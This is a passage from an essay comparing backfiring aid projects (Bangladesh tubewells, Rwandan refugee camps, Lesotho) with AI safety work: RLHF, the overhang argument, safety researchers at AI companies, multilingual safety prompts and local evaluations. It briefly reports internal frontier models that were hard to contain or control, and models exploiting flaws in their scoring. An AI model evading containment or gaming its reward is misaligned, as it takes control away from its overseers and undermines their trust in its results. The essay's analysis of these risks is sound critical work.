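Newer evidence from Araihazar partly answers this objection. In a study published in the medical journal JAMA in November 2025, Fen Wu and colleagues measured how much urinary arsenic fell over the years in 10,977 adults who had enrolled between 2000 and 2002 (HealthDay, *Reduced arsenic exposure in drinking water linked to lower mortality*, 2025). People with larger drops had a lower risk of dying from chronic disease, according to State of the Planet, while those who kept drinking high-arsenic water saw no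 improvement. The difference was up to 50 percent, according to the press release quoted in *Reducing Arsenic in Drinking Water Cuts Risk of Death*. In NIH's *Arsenic reduction linked to lower risk of death*, co-author Lex van Geen argues that stopping exposure also prevents deaths from arsenic people have already drunk.

The JAMA study is better evidence about adults than the economists had. They obtained ages at death from only 53 percent of households and followed deaths only to 2010, which is early for diseases that take decades to develop. Arsenic drunk before 2000 might explain some of the later deaths that the economists attribute to switching. But the JAMA study did not randomly assign people to clean water, and those who cut their exposure may have been richer or more careful. It also covers chronic disease in adults, so it cannot show what happened to children.

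Both findings may be right. The switch could have harmed young children immediately while benefiting adults slowly. The campaign probably backfired for children in Barisal with no deep well nearby, but its net effect on the country is unknown.

Buchmann and colleagues count the original wells as a success, even with the arsenic, because they moved nearly the whole rural population off water that regularly killed children. They advise against persuading families to give up a shallow well unless an equally germ-free source is nearby. If the JAMA result is right, leaving adults on the old wells would also cause deaths, so the best policy would have been to build the deep wells first.

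### How RLHF works

Technical AI safety research also produces tools that act on more than one danger. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is probably the most widely used of them. It trains a model toward answers that people rate highly, in roughly these steps:

1. A developer starts with a language model that has learned to predict the next word in a huge body of text. Such a model can continue a text fluently, but it may respond to a question with a list of similar questions.
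2. People write good answers to sample requests, and the developer trains the model to imitate them. This is called supervised fine-tuning.
3. The model produces several answers to the same request, and people mark which one they prefer.
4. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score that predicts those choices. In the usual formula, the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^(b−a)), where a and b are the two scores. If A scores one point higher, the predicted chance is 73 percent, and with a two-point lead it is 88 percent.
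5. Reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, adjusts the first model so that its answers score higher. A penalty keeps it from moving too far from where it started, because otherwise it tends to find strange answers that the reward model overrates.

RLHF appealed to safety researchers because people can often recognize a good result even when it is hard to write a formula for what they want. Richard Ngo (2026) describes in *What just happened?* how researchers first used the method to teach simple behaviours in toy environments and then applied it to language models. Paul Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and Jan Leike, who all worked on it, saw it as a first step toward scalable oversight, meaning ways for people to supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check. RLHF has an obvious weakness as a safety tool, because it rewards answers that people approve of, and people sometimes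 approve of wrong answers.

RLHF was also very good for products. OpenAI's raters preferred the answers of InstructGPT, a model trained with RLHF, to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size. At DeepMind, Irving led the work on a similar chatbot called Sparrow. Demis Hassabis, the company's head, later said, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot". ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, drew on the techniques behind InstructGPT and on the code of WebGPT, an earlier system that browsed the internet. Some safety researchers had worked on WebGPT because they believed a model that could look things up would be more honest.

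### Ngo's charge and Christiano's defence

Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then at OpenAI, argues that people who called themselves alignment researchers did much to bring powerful AI closer. He sees little difference between the papers that led to InstructGPT and what someone trying only to build stronger AI would have done. He calls the launch of ChatGPT one of the most accelerating events in the field's history, because it drew many billions of dollars into AI. He uses the term "pessimization" for people's tendency to produce the opposite of what they set out to do.

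He thinks that people whose work keeps having the opposite of its stated effect should not be trusted with great power, and neither should a community that fails to hold them to account. He does not claim to know that faster progress has been bad for the world, and thinks nobody can calculate this reliably.

Christiano has defended his work on RLHF in a retrospective, which Ngo quotes. He argues first that RLHF mattered little to ChatGPT, which would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only to imitate good conversations, as in step 2. Ngo replies by citing the InstructGPT comparison, in which he believes the larger model had already had supervised fine-tuning. He adds that Sydney, an early Microsoft chatbot trained without RLHF, became notorious for its unhinged replies. Neither point is conclusive. Beth Barnes, another researcher, told Ngo that InstructGPT's lead was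 probably inflated because its developers had trained it to please the raters. Careful supervised training might still have produced a good chatbot, even though Sydney behaved badly. RLHF probably made chatbots better and made them arrive sooner, but nobody knows by how much.

If one safety researcher had refused to work on RLHF, another would probably have done it. OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all scaled up language models and then added RLHF. But as Ngo points out, many of the people who would have done it anyway also worried about AI and used the same excuse. If nobody in the safety community had done this work, the field would have changed much more than if a single researcher had refused.

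### The overhang argument

Christiano's second argument accepts that RLHF sped up AI progress but holds that this may have been for the best. If researchers avoid RLHF, he argues, progress will be slower for a while, but people will underestimate AI for longer and an "overhang" will build up. An overhang is unused potential, such as abilities that a model already has but nobody has learned to bring out. When somebody taps it, investment will surge and change will be faster and more abrupt, with less time to respond. Christiano would also rather see the training of a world-changing AI cost $10 billion than $1 billion, because a project that is already expensive has less room to grow suddenly.

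Ngo has several objections. Doing things earlier usually lets people do more later, and Christiano himself has argued that AI progress builds on itself. The overhang argument also needs some limit that will slow progress once the easy gains are gone. Safety advocates have found reasons to speed up algorithms, investment and public awareness, each time assuming that something else would be the limit. Their best candidate was the supply of computer chips, but spending on AI made up 39 percent of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025, so chip supply is a weaker limit than it looked. Many of the same people now take seriously the idea that AI could improve itself rapidly through software alone, in which case saving up chips was never the main danger.

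The argument has some merit, since a world that first met chatbots in 2026 might have coped worse than one that had had four years to get used to them. But it is very hard to test, because fast progress after 2022 fits Ngo's view that early work compounds, and Christiano can reply that progress would have been even faster after a delay.

The overhang argument is that people should accept some harm now for a benefit later, and the well-switching campaign in effect made the same kind of trade. Families in Bangladesh exchanged a slow poison for a more immediate risk of infection, and the hoped-for benefit was decades away. Researchers could eventually estimate both the harm and the benefit, because some neighbours had clean wells and some adults kept drinking arsenic. AI has no such comparison group. The campaign's planners did not know they were making a trade, although they could have worked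 it out, whereas researchers who used the overhang argument knew they were speeding up AI and accepted this. These researchers were better informed than the planners, but they also had a motive to believe the argument, because it let them do prestigious work.

In Barisal the harm was concentrated where families had no good alternative, but some safety researchers had the option of keeping quiet. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest groups in the field, kept its research private by default for fear of helping AI developers. More than a year before step-by-step reasoning became common, a researcher known as Janus knew that it improved models' performance but did not publicize this widely. Researchers gain little from such restraint, however. In a comment on Ngo's essay, a member of ACS, a small alignment research group, describes deciding in 2023 not to pursue several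 ideas that would have made models more capable. The group then had trouble keeping staff and raising money. Donors who learn only about a group's output won't know what harmful work it decided against.

RLHF clearly had a capabilities side effect. Whether it also backfired is unknown.

### The doomed rock climber

In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) make a more general argument that would apply even to safety research no company could sell. They imagine a climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her get higher but won't stop her from eventually falling. Anybody who cares about her should refuse to give it to her, because a fall from higher up would kill her, while a fall from four feet would only break a few bones.

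Applied to AI, the argument has four premises:

1. A safety failure will certainly occur. The philosophers suggest counting as a failure any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is expected to be when it first fails, the worse the expected result.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at the first failure.
4. If you expect an action to make things worse, you should not do it.

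It follows that people should not provide AI safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues offer this argument as a puzzle and invite readers to find the faulty premise. They exclude ordinary precautions such as sterilizing surgical instruments from the argument, because a sterilized scalpel does not grow more dangerous.

The argument depends heavily on its first premise. Suppose that without a safety measure a failure is certain and would kill 10,000 people. With the measure, AI grows more powerful, so a failure would kill 15,000, but the chance of one falls to 50%. Expected deaths fall from 10,000 to 7,500, so the measure is worth having. The argument works only if safety can delay failure but can hardly ever prevent it.

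Cappelen and colleagues give three reasons to believe this. Every safety measure depends on fallible people and institutions, which limits how reliable it can be. Safety also requires increasing precision, while almost any careless use of great power does damage. And even if AI improves safety as fast as it adds to the danger, the balance will fluctuate, and one bad moment may be enough to cause failure. These are good reasons to doubt that safety will ever be perfect, but they don't show that failure is certain, particularly if people can decide to stop making AI more powerful.

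One of the philosophers' own examples shows a different problem with the second premise. A terrorist plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city, and you can save only the village. If only the size of the first attack mattered, you should let the village be destroyed, because otherwise the first attack will be on the town. That is absurd, since saving the village saves 2,000 people. Cappelen and colleagues reply that a small early disaster might prompt precautions that save the town, but they accept that such cases need careful weighing. The size of the first failure therefore cannot settle the matter on its own.

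"AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?" gives less weight to the idea that people learn from failure. It compares safety measures to chalk, which lets a climber get higher before falling, and argues that if chalk is a mistake on one climb, it is a mistake on every climb. This overlooks how one fall can change the next climb. Bangladesh tested millions of wells after doctors discovered arsenic poisoning, and international guidelines changed after the study of iron supplements and malaria. In both cases people died before anyone learned from the failure, so these examples offer little comfort if the first AI disaster leaves no chance to learn from it.

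The tubewells also test the claim that the benefits of a powerful technology are too speculative to set against its dangers. The wells' success made the arsenic problem bigger, because each new well exposed more people. Yet if Buchmann and colleagues are right, Bangladesh was still better off with the wells than without them. That comparison was possible because the wells' benefits and harm were both limited. Past successes of this kind are a poor guide to a technology that might kill everyone.

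The third premise fits some safety work much better than the rest. RLHF resembles chalk because it helped companies turn unreliable models into products, which gave them a reason to build bigger ones. A test that leads a company to withhold a dangerous model has the opposite effect. Cappelen and colleagues also concede that some measures are like handholds fixed to the rock, which make the climb easier but can break a fall. Their argument therefore supports choosing safety research carefully, and perhaps limiting how powerful AI becomes. They mention bans on some kinds of AI research and restrictions on hardware as possible conclusions.

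### A safety instruction in sixteen languages

A safety measure can also work where its developers test it and fail elsewhere. In *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (2026), Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist who treats sex offenders, reports an apparent example. "Iatrogenesis" is the medical word for harm caused by treatment.

Fukui ran simulations in which ten AI characters, all played by the same language model, spent a week in a residential facility under an authority figure. Over 15 rounds of conversation, the script introduced sexual pressure, coercion and punishment for anyone who resisted. He varied how many characters, from none to all ten, received a safety instruction of about 200 tokens (words or parts of words) to refuse to take part in harm and to protect the vulnerable. He then scored each conversation on an index that rose with private thoughts and sexual words and fell with protective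 words.

In the first study, 150 runs with Meta's Llama 3.3 model, the instruction worked in English. The index was 1.84 standard deviations lower when all ten characters had the instruction than when none did. In Japanese it was 0.77 standard deviations higher. Fukui's explanation is that in Japanese about 89 percent of the protective remarks were appeals to group harmony, such as suggestions that everybody should support each other, which can leave a victim with no help. In English only 41 percent were, and more of the remarks defended a particular person.

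He then tested the instruction in 16 languages, over 1,174 runs. It lowered the index in eight languages, including English, Russian and Turkish. In the other eight it raised the index or did not reduce it, with the largest rises in Dutch, Italian and French. In a later study he tried to fix the problem by telling characters to address each other by name, but this made the index worse.

The reversal is less certain than it sounds. When Fukui repeated the test with two other models, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-Next, the instruction had no significant effect in Japanese, and any change was in the helpful direction. The upward trend in the eight less favourable languages was not statistically significant when he pooled them. He also gave the safety instruction only in English and acknowledges that the model may simply have handled it badly while responding in another language.

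The index is doubtful because it treats private thoughts as a sign of something wrong. The split between the two groups of languages came entirely from those thoughts, and the groups did not differ significantly in sexual or protective language. When the script forced characters into intimacy, the fully instructed Japanese groups refused in 74 percent of cases, compared with 37 percent in English, which does not look like a collapse of safety. Fukui also counted keywords from lists that Claude had translated and no native speaker had checked. A safety instruction can clearly have different effects in different languages, but the study gives only weak evidence that it does harm.

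### Testing AI where people use it

Places differ in more than language. Ireri, Abungu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* that most safety tests assume conditions found in rich countries. In January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced a $50 million project to bring AI tools to 1,000 clinics in Rwanda and other African countries. Only 40 percent of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable electricity, and the region has 1.55 doctors, nurses and midwives per 1,000 people, about a third of what the World Health Organization considers necessary. An understaffed clinic might miss a wrong recommendation that a well-staffed hospital would catch, and the error might then affect other services that depend on the clinic.

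Ireri and colleagues compare this with the global campaign to eradicate malaria, which began in 1955. The campaign relied on sustained spraying and varied little between regions. It succeeded in many places but failed in Africa, where the money went to eradication while health systems were too weak to treat existing cases.

Ireri and colleagues also object to how companies define catastrophe. Anthropic and OpenAI use thresholds of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A $200 billion loss would be about 6 percent of Britain's annual output but around 150 percent of Kenya's. They propose a threshold of 5 percent of a country's own output, which for São Tomé and Príncipe, the smallest African economy, would be about $40 million. The threshold matters because testers tend to look for dangers that would cross it.

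Ireri and colleagues write that a model which learns to exploit flaws in its scoring will do so "in Lagos or London", because the mathematics of training is the same. Unfamiliar languages and conditions may expose faults that tests elsewhere missed. This makes local testing useful to everyone, but the case for it still rests on a prediction. They report no test in which a model passed in a rich country and then failed in an African clinic.

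Local tests are also slow and expensive. The hardware to run the largest open models costs between $40,000 and $300,000 even second-hand, and in many fields somebody would first have to collect the local data. A careful test may not finish until after the system is in use, but speeding it up may mean relying on guesses about local conditions. The clinic project could avoid some of this problem by introducing the tools in stages and comparing clinics that have them with clinics still waiting. To learn from Barisal, it would have to record the health of all its patients, including those with conditions the tools were never meant to treat.

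## Aid to the Rwandan refugee camps, and safety work inside AI companies

The agencies that paid for Bangladesh's tubewells did not know the water contained arsenic, but aid workers in the Rwandan refugee camps of 1994 learned within weeks that they were feeding people who had just organized a genocide. They had to decide whether to carry on. Some AI safety researchers face a milder version of that choice. They think frontier developers are building something very dangerous, but they join, fund or even found such companies, hoping to make the result less bad.

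### How the killers came to run the camps

Between April and July 1994, extremists from Rwanda's Hutu majority murdered at least 500,000 people, most of them from the Tutsi minority. Some estimates reach a million. The genocide ended when a mainly Tutsi rebel army won the civil war. About two million Rwandans, mostly Hutu, fled abroad that year. Some feared reprisals, while others obeyed or feared their leaders. Those leaders and the defeated army left with them.

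The first large camp was at Benaco in Tanzania. *Rwandan Refugee Camps in Zaire and Tanzania 1994-1995* (Binet, 2026) reconstructs what happened there and elsewhere from interviews with staff of Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), a medical charity with several national sections, and from its internal messages. The year before, food for refugees from Burundi had run short and many had become malnourished, so this time MSF's teams concentrated on getting the technical work right. Aid agencies let the refugees settle in the same communes as at home, under the same mayors.

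This worked well. Food reached 150,000 people without violence, and within about ten days of the refugees' arrival MSF began a measles vaccination campaign that reached 90 percent coverage. Nicolas de Torrenté, an MSF administrator at Benaco, shook hands with a mayor who was a notorious killer. He saw that the refugees were well organized but did not work out why.

Le Monde reported on 11 June that Tutsi who had escaped were accusing some of the mayors of leading massacres. By then the UN refugee agency, UNHCR, was paying the mayors $24 a month as assistants, and its spokesperson described them as innocent until proven otherwise. The people who designed the camps did not use this local knowledge, though they had little time to ask in the first days.

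The leaders' control depended on the lists they made of who was entitled to food. They added people who did not exist and kept the surplus. At Katale, a camp near the Zairean town of Goma, agencies were supplying 220,000 registered refugees when one aid coordinator put the real number at 140,000 or fewer. On those figures, more than a third of the rations had no real recipient, yet 10 percent of the refugees were malnourished. At nearby Mugunga, a UNHCR official estimated that the defeated army was taking 40 to 60 percent of the aid.

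The leaders also decided whom the agencies hired, and in Tanzania they taxed the wages. According to the website Crimes of War, a Catholic relief organization near the town of Bukavu employed Rwanda's former minister for women, Pauline Nyiramasuhuko. An international tribunal convicted her of genocide in 2011. Militias attacked refugees who tried to go home, which kept people and therefore food in the camps, as the leaders wanted.

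### The Joint Evaluation

Donor governments, UN bodies and charities paid for an unusually large inquiry, the Joint Evaluation of Emergency Assistance to Rwanda. Its four studies employed 52 consultants and researchers. A team from the Overseas Development Institute studied the relief work, and the institute's *The Joint Evaluation of Emergency Assistance to Rwanda* (1996) summarizes the results. The team interviewed 480 people from donors, agencies and governments but only about 140 aid recipients. African researchers had almost no part in the inquiry, which its steering committee regretted in the preface to the synthesis report, *The International Response to Conflict and Genocide* (Eriksson, 1996).

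The evaluators found that agencies had handed food to the former leaders because this was quick, and that doing so had strengthened the leaders' power. Old people and families headed by women went hungry as a result. The agencies soon knew this but struggled to bypass the leaders, partly because the camps were huge and violent. But some agencies began giving food directly to households much earlier than others, so the evaluators concluded that the agencies' attitudes had contributed to the delay.

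The evaluators did not condemn the relief effort as a whole. About 850,000 people crossed into the Goma area in five days in July, and some 50,000 died there within a month, mainly of cholera and dysentery. Given the scale, the evaluators thought the agencies deserved credit for keeping the toll from going much higher. There was no mass starvation in the region. The aid saved many lives, and it also strengthened people who were preparing another war.

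The evaluators blamed governments above all. The Security Council had failed to stop the genocide and then failed to make the camps safe. Western soldiers came to Goma to help with relief but had no orders to deal with the violence, even though medical staff had to leave the cholera centres at nightfall. A workable force did not begin to police the camps until March 1995, and it was made up of Zairean presidential guards whom UNHCR paid and equipped. In Eriksson's summary, humanitarian action had substituted for political action. By 1996 the humanitarian effort was costing about $1 million a day.

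Feedback in the camps was fast, unlike in the PlayPump campaign. MSF staff were comparing the leaders' lists with their own vaccination records in June 1994, and UNHCR publicly described the leaders' control of food in October. The information reached people who could have sent police or troops, but they did not send any in response.

### Why MSF split

By autumn the worst of the emergency was over. An MSF survey at Katale had found 41 deaths per 10,000 people a day in the first weeks. In November, a doctor with MSF's Belgian section put the rate at 1.1 in the camps where the section worked. On 28 October the board of MSF's French section voted to leave all the camps. The French section pulled out of Zaire in November and Tanzania in December, while the Belgian and Dutch sections stayed until the end of 1995, as Binet recounts.

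Dominique Martin, a programme manager in Paris, argued in a message to the field that MSF should leave. He said theft of aid was a secondary issue. If it were the main one, MSF would have to stay once there was an honest census, and he thought staying would still be wrong because the agencies' presence made the leaders look like a legitimate government. MSF had no mandate beyond the one it gave itself, so it was free to refuse.

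Wouter Kok, the Dutch section's coordinator in Tanzania, thought that withholding aid would turn doctors into judges. He argued that a medical organization could denounce the killers but should not punish them by withholding food or treatment, because punishment was a matter for a court. The Dutch section's heads of mission in the region also argued that their patients were women and children and that their teams did not hand out food. Alex Parisel, the Belgian coordinator in Goma, called for "humanitarian resistance", which meant staying to fight for a census, cut the camp leaders' income and report their actions. He thought an agency that left would have nothing new to report.

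Françoise Bouchet-Saulnier, MSF's legal adviser in Paris, noticed how this last argument developed. The sections had begun collecting evidence to explain why they were leaving. Then some people wanted to keep the evidence up to date, and eventually the need to do so became a reason to stay.

Fiona Terry, who coordinated the French section's work in Tanzania, supported leaving but was furious about how Paris handled it. In mid-October the sections had agreed to spend six weeks pressing governments to act, but two weeks into that period she learned by fax that the board had decided to leave. She replied that the theft of aid was a weak argument for leaving Tanzania, where charities supervised the distribution of food to families. She also warned that if other sections took over the French hospital at Lumasi camp, "we will only look stupid". In late November the Dutch section offered to take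 it over. Terry objected, and the hospital went to a British charity, Christian Outreach.

The public message was also muddled. The Moscow Times' *Charity Quits Camps* opened by explaining that refugees were eating better than local Tanzanians, and quoted Terry on the two groups' malnutrition rates. The opening gave no information about the genocide.

Terry later wrote a book, *Condemned to Repeat?*, about the camps and three similar cases involving Afghan, Cambodian and Central American refugees. According to the summary on MSF's page for the book, its central paradox is that aid intended to relieve suffering can sustain the oppression that causes it. Terry argues that agencies should look at the politics before they start, which MSF's teams at Benaco were too busy to do, but she does not conclude that they should stop giving aid.

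The agencies' strongest means of pressure was a joint threat to leave. On 2 November, a group of 13 to 15 agencies in Goma (documents differ on the number) warned that they might all leave unless somebody separated the killers from the other refugees. Parisel claimed that the group supplied 60 percent of the aid there. The UN Secretary-General proposed sending thousands of troops, but governments never sent them. Samantha Bolton, MSF's press officer in the region, recalls that the militias responded by moving their bases just outside the camps and having civilian groups deal with the agencies. Most of the agencies stayed, and Parisel later doubted that they would have carried out the threat.

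In late 1996 Rwanda's army and its Congolese allies broke up the camps by force. Hundreds of thousands of refugees went home, and soldiers killed many of those who fled deeper into Zaire. Nobody can tell whether the aid agencies would have prevented this by leaving together in 1994, or only brought more deaths sooner.

### Does food aid prolong wars?

The camps show that aid can strengthen one side in a conflict, but not how often it does. Donors send food to countries at war, so a simple comparison of countries would show more aid where there is more fighting, even if the aid did no harm.

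The economists Nathan Nunn and Nancy Qian tried to solve this problem in *US Food Aid and Civil Conflict* (2014). The US government used to buy surplus wheat to support farmers' prices, and it shipped much of that wheat abroad. Countries that regularly received food aid therefore got more of it after a good American harvest, for reasons unrelated to their own politics. Nunn and Qian studied 125 countries between 1971 and 2006, comparing how conflict changed in regular and occasional recipients after good American harvests. They concluded that more US food aid made civil wars more common by making them last longer, though it did not seem to start them.

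Paul Christian and Christopher Barrett challenged this in *Revisiting the Effect of Food Aid on Conflict*, a paper first circulated in 2017. Over the period, wheat production and civil conflict both rose and then levelled off or fell, and conflict did so particularly in the regular recipients. Two slow trends like these will line up whether or not one causes the other. The comparison of wells in Barisal ran a similar risk.

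Christian and Barrett then reassigned the aid shipments at random among the recipient countries, which should have removed any real effect. The method still indicated that aid caused conflict. It did so even in simulations where they had made aid reduce conflict. This seriously weakens Nunn and Qian's result, though it does not show that food aid is harmless. The general effect is unknown, and the evidence that aid can help sustain a war still comes mostly from cases like Goma, where people saw soldiers drive off with the food.

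### "Someone else will do it"

Terry's worry about the hospital at Lumasi is a version of an argument that people in many fields give for staying where they are: if they leave, someone else will do their work, so their leaving changes nothing.

Suppose that ten agencies each supply a tenth of the aid in a camp, and that when one leaves, the others replace 90 percent of what it gave. Its departure then cuts the total by only 1 percent. Each agency can therefore conclude that leaving would make little difference, even though the aid would stop if all ten left.

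| Agencies that leave | Aid that still arrives | Share each remaining agency must supply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 11% |
| 5 | 95% | 19% |
| 9 | 91% | 91% |
| 10 | 0% | none remain |

The assumption fails in the third row, because one agency cannot suddenly do nine times its former work. Replacement must therefore break down well before the last departure. A group that supplies 60 percent of the aid, as Parisel claimed the agencies in Goma did, may already be too large to replace. The calculation for a single agency is correct, but it does not apply to agencies that could act together.

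If others will replace nearly everything a departing agency gave, its departure barely hurts either the militia or the patients. People tend to apply this argument to only one of the two. An agency cannot consistently claim both that leaving would achieve nothing and that it would abandon thousands of sick people. It can claim that its replacement would be worse, for example by treating patients less well or giving in to the leaders more easily. Somebody can check that claim, because it is about one particular successor.

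Even if leaving would have little effect, an organization still has to decide what it is willing to do itself. The French section mostly accepted that its departure would not bring down the camp leaders, but it left because it did not want to be one of the ten.

### The companies that safety advocates helped to build

AI companies have committed no atrocity like the one the camp leaders had organized. The leaders openly meant to resume their war, whereas the harm that safety researchers fear from AI is a forecast that many informed people reject. The companies also sell products customers choose and find useful, and some of their founders share the researchers' fears. The narrower similarity is that, in both cases, people strengthen an organization they consider dangerous in exchange for a chance to limit the damage.

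Safety advocates have been close to three of the leading developers from the start. Shane Legg, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Legg had written his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence and took its dangers seriously. The founders met an early investor, Peter Thiel, through a conference run by the organization that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who went on to fund much of the safety field, also invested. Google bought DeepMind in 2014. DeepMind's founders then spent years seeking a legal structure that would limit Google's control over their technology, but the talks ended in 2021 without one.

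OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, partly because Elon Musk and others feared what Google might do with DeepMind. Two years later Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gave it $30 million over three years, and in return Open Philanthropy's head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy said it expected the main benefit to come from the partnership, not the money, and disclosed close personal ties between Karnofsky and OpenAI staff. The grant was more than a fifth of the roughly $130 million in donations that OpenAI's nonprofit has reported. In 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion.

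In retrospect, some critics think the grant let OpenAI benefit from the safety field's good reputation and made the world more dangerous. A longtime participant in these debates replies that the obvious alternative was little better, because MIRI had been planning to build a self-improving AI with a small team. Others doubt that MIRI still had that plan by 2016.

Karnofsky left the board in 2021, and Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined it the same year. In November 2023 she and three other directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, because they no longer trusted him to be candid with them. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman returned within five days, and Toner left the board. The board seat had carried the formal power to remove the head of the company, but that power was of little use when the staff could credibly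 threaten to leave together.

Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI after disagreements with its leadership and founded Anthropic in 2021, promising to put safety first. Jaan Tallinn led its first funding round, of $124 million, and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune also funds Coefficient Giving's grants, took part. In the camps, the equivalent would have been leaving an aid agency one distrusted to set up another. The new agency might have been better, but it would still have added to the total supply of aid.

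### The case against helping

In *What just happened?*, Ngo argues that OpenAI's safety staff did much more than improve its chatbots with RLHF. Amodei, then one of its leading safety researchers, pushed to make language models bigger. The journalist Karen Hao reports that he told her in 2019 he wanted a model capable enough to discuss people's values with them and learn from their feedback. As Ngo understands it, Paul Christiano opposed this strategy inside the company and Geoffrey Irving supported it.

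Amodei then led the training of GPT-3 on 10,000 specialized chips. By Hao's account, researchers at the time considered a few dozen a lot. He hoped to get far enough ahead to have time to make the models safe before releasing them. He and several other future founders of Anthropic also published the "scaling laws" paper, which describes how predictably a model improves with more data, computing power and size. Ngo believes that this paper did a lot to convince other researchers that very powerful AI was within reach. Another critic calls the group "moderate accelerationists" and argues that no later safety work could make up for how much they sped up AI development.

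Both critics have to show that nobody else would have done the same. Hao argues that in 2019 nobody would have. Google's managers did not fully commit to language models until ChatGPT alarmed them, and a Chinese researcher told her that no team in China could have raised $1 billion for so vague a goal. But other companies were also building larger models. Nvidia, Google and Microsoft each announced a record-sized language model in the year before GPT-3. Microsoft's had 17 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, while GPT-3 had 175 billion. Another company would probably have done the same as OpenAI, but later and with less money. Today several companies would quickly take the place of any that stopped. The argument that someone else will do it was therefore weakest when safety advocates had the most influence over what happened.

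Ngo's other complaint is about silence. He can find no public criticism of OpenAI that Christiano made while working there, and he thinks Christiano's reputation for careful thought gave credibility to a strategy that Christiano partly opposed. Ngo also criticizes himself. He once voted down a forum post that questioned the field's closeness to AI companies, because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI, and he is now horrified that he did. The MSF sections that stayed in the camps at least published reports on what the leaders were doing. Speaking out about OpenAI could cost people money even after they had left. In May 2024 Vox reported that the company had asked departing staff to promise never to criticize it or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the condition.

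### The case for being inside

*Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) gives Anthropic's defence of building frontier models. It argues that some dangers may appear only in the most capable models, so researchers who want to study them need access to such models, which are too expensive for a university or charity to build. This is a strong argument for access but a weaker one for building, because METR and Britain's AI Security Institute test frontier models without training any. However, they see only what companies agree to show them.

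Defenders also argue that a careful company can influence the rest of the industry. It can show that a precaution is commercially viable, and its rivals may then copy it, as several did with Anthropic's safety framework. It can also speak to governments with an authority that outsiders lack. One defender expects Anthropic to support a pause in AI development if one becomes possible. A sceptic answers that a company that believes in its own good intentions will tend to see its lead as good for safety, and so will always find a reason not to stop yet.

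The most common defence is that somebody will lead the field, so it should be people who worry about the risks. This is the claim about a worse successor, and Anthropic's history offers some evidence for it. The company trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. A developer that cared only about its market would be unlikely to do that. But OpenAI released ChatGPT in November, and the race that Anthropic had hoped not to start began anyway. One company's restraint delayed it by a few months at most, much as the ten-agency calculation would predict.

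Some people now claim that Anthropic employs most of the AI safety field's talent. The claim is hard to check because it depends on who counts as talent. Google DeepMind and OpenAI have safety teams, and many respected researchers work at nonprofits, universities and government institutes. Many of Anthropic's staff care about safety but work on making Claude more capable or on selling it. The reasoning may be circular if people judge talent partly by who Anthropic hires. The claim also leaves out most people who work on laws and campaigns.

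If it is even roughly true, Anthropic could not easily replace its safety researchers, so their departure would matter by more than 1 percent. But a large part of the field would also depend for its salaries, shares and access on a company it is supposed to judge, and would have to be careful about criticizing that company in public.

How much this dependence matters may soon become clearer. Axios reported on 24 November 2026, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be released safely. Both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and these have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow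 its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe.

The report supports working inside AI companies in one respect, because these employees know about the danger before anyone else does. They have local knowledge, as the MSF teams did by the autumn of 1994, but it is unknown whether that knowledge will change what the companies do. An employee who resigns alone gives it up and can probably be replaced. A large group with agreed conditions would be much harder to ignore, as OpenAI's staff showed in 2023 when they wanted Altman back. Its members would have to agree beforehand which test result or company decision would make them leave. The agencies in Goma published their conditions without setting a date, and most of them were still there a year later.

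## The Thaba-Tseka project in Lesotho, and voluntary company safety commitments

Between 1975 and 1984, the World Bank, Canada's aid agency and the government of Lesotho tried to modernize farming in the mountain district of Thaba-Tseka. Farming hardly changed, but the government gained more control over the district. *The Anti-Politics Machine* (1990), the book by anthropologist James Ferguson that made the project famous, argues that development agencies turn political questions into technical ones. Voluntary safety frameworks, in which AI companies promise to test their models and hold back dangerous ones, are open to the same criticism. They replace the question of whether a company should keep building more powerful AI with the question of whether a model has crossed a threshold.

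### Miners described as farmers

The planners relied on a 1975 World Bank report that portrayed Lesotho as a traditional farming society barely touched by the modern economy. *Your Book Review*, an Astral Codex Ten essay on Ferguson's study, traces the report's errors. The Bank saw that crops brought in little income and concluded that people were subsistence farmers who needed better tools and access to markets. It also saw young men crossing the border to work and assumed that failing farms had recently forced them to go. Both explanations were plausible, and apparently nobody checked them.

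Men from Lesotho had been working in South Africa for about a century. According to figures Ferguson cites, wages earned there supplied roughly 70 percent of the average rural household's income in the 1970s, and crops about 6 percent. Rural households were mostly miners' families who also did some farming. Their prospects depended on mine wages and apartheid laws, neither of which a farming project could change. The laws let the men work in South Africa but kept their families from settling there.

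Ludewig notes in *Reading Notes*, a summary of Ferguson's chapters, that only 5 percent of the land could grow crops and 90 percent was fit only for grazing, so the planners concentrated on livestock. They saw overcrowded pastures and thin cattle whose owners rarely sold any, even when short of money. They wanted people to keep fewer, better animals on controlled pasture and raise them for sale.

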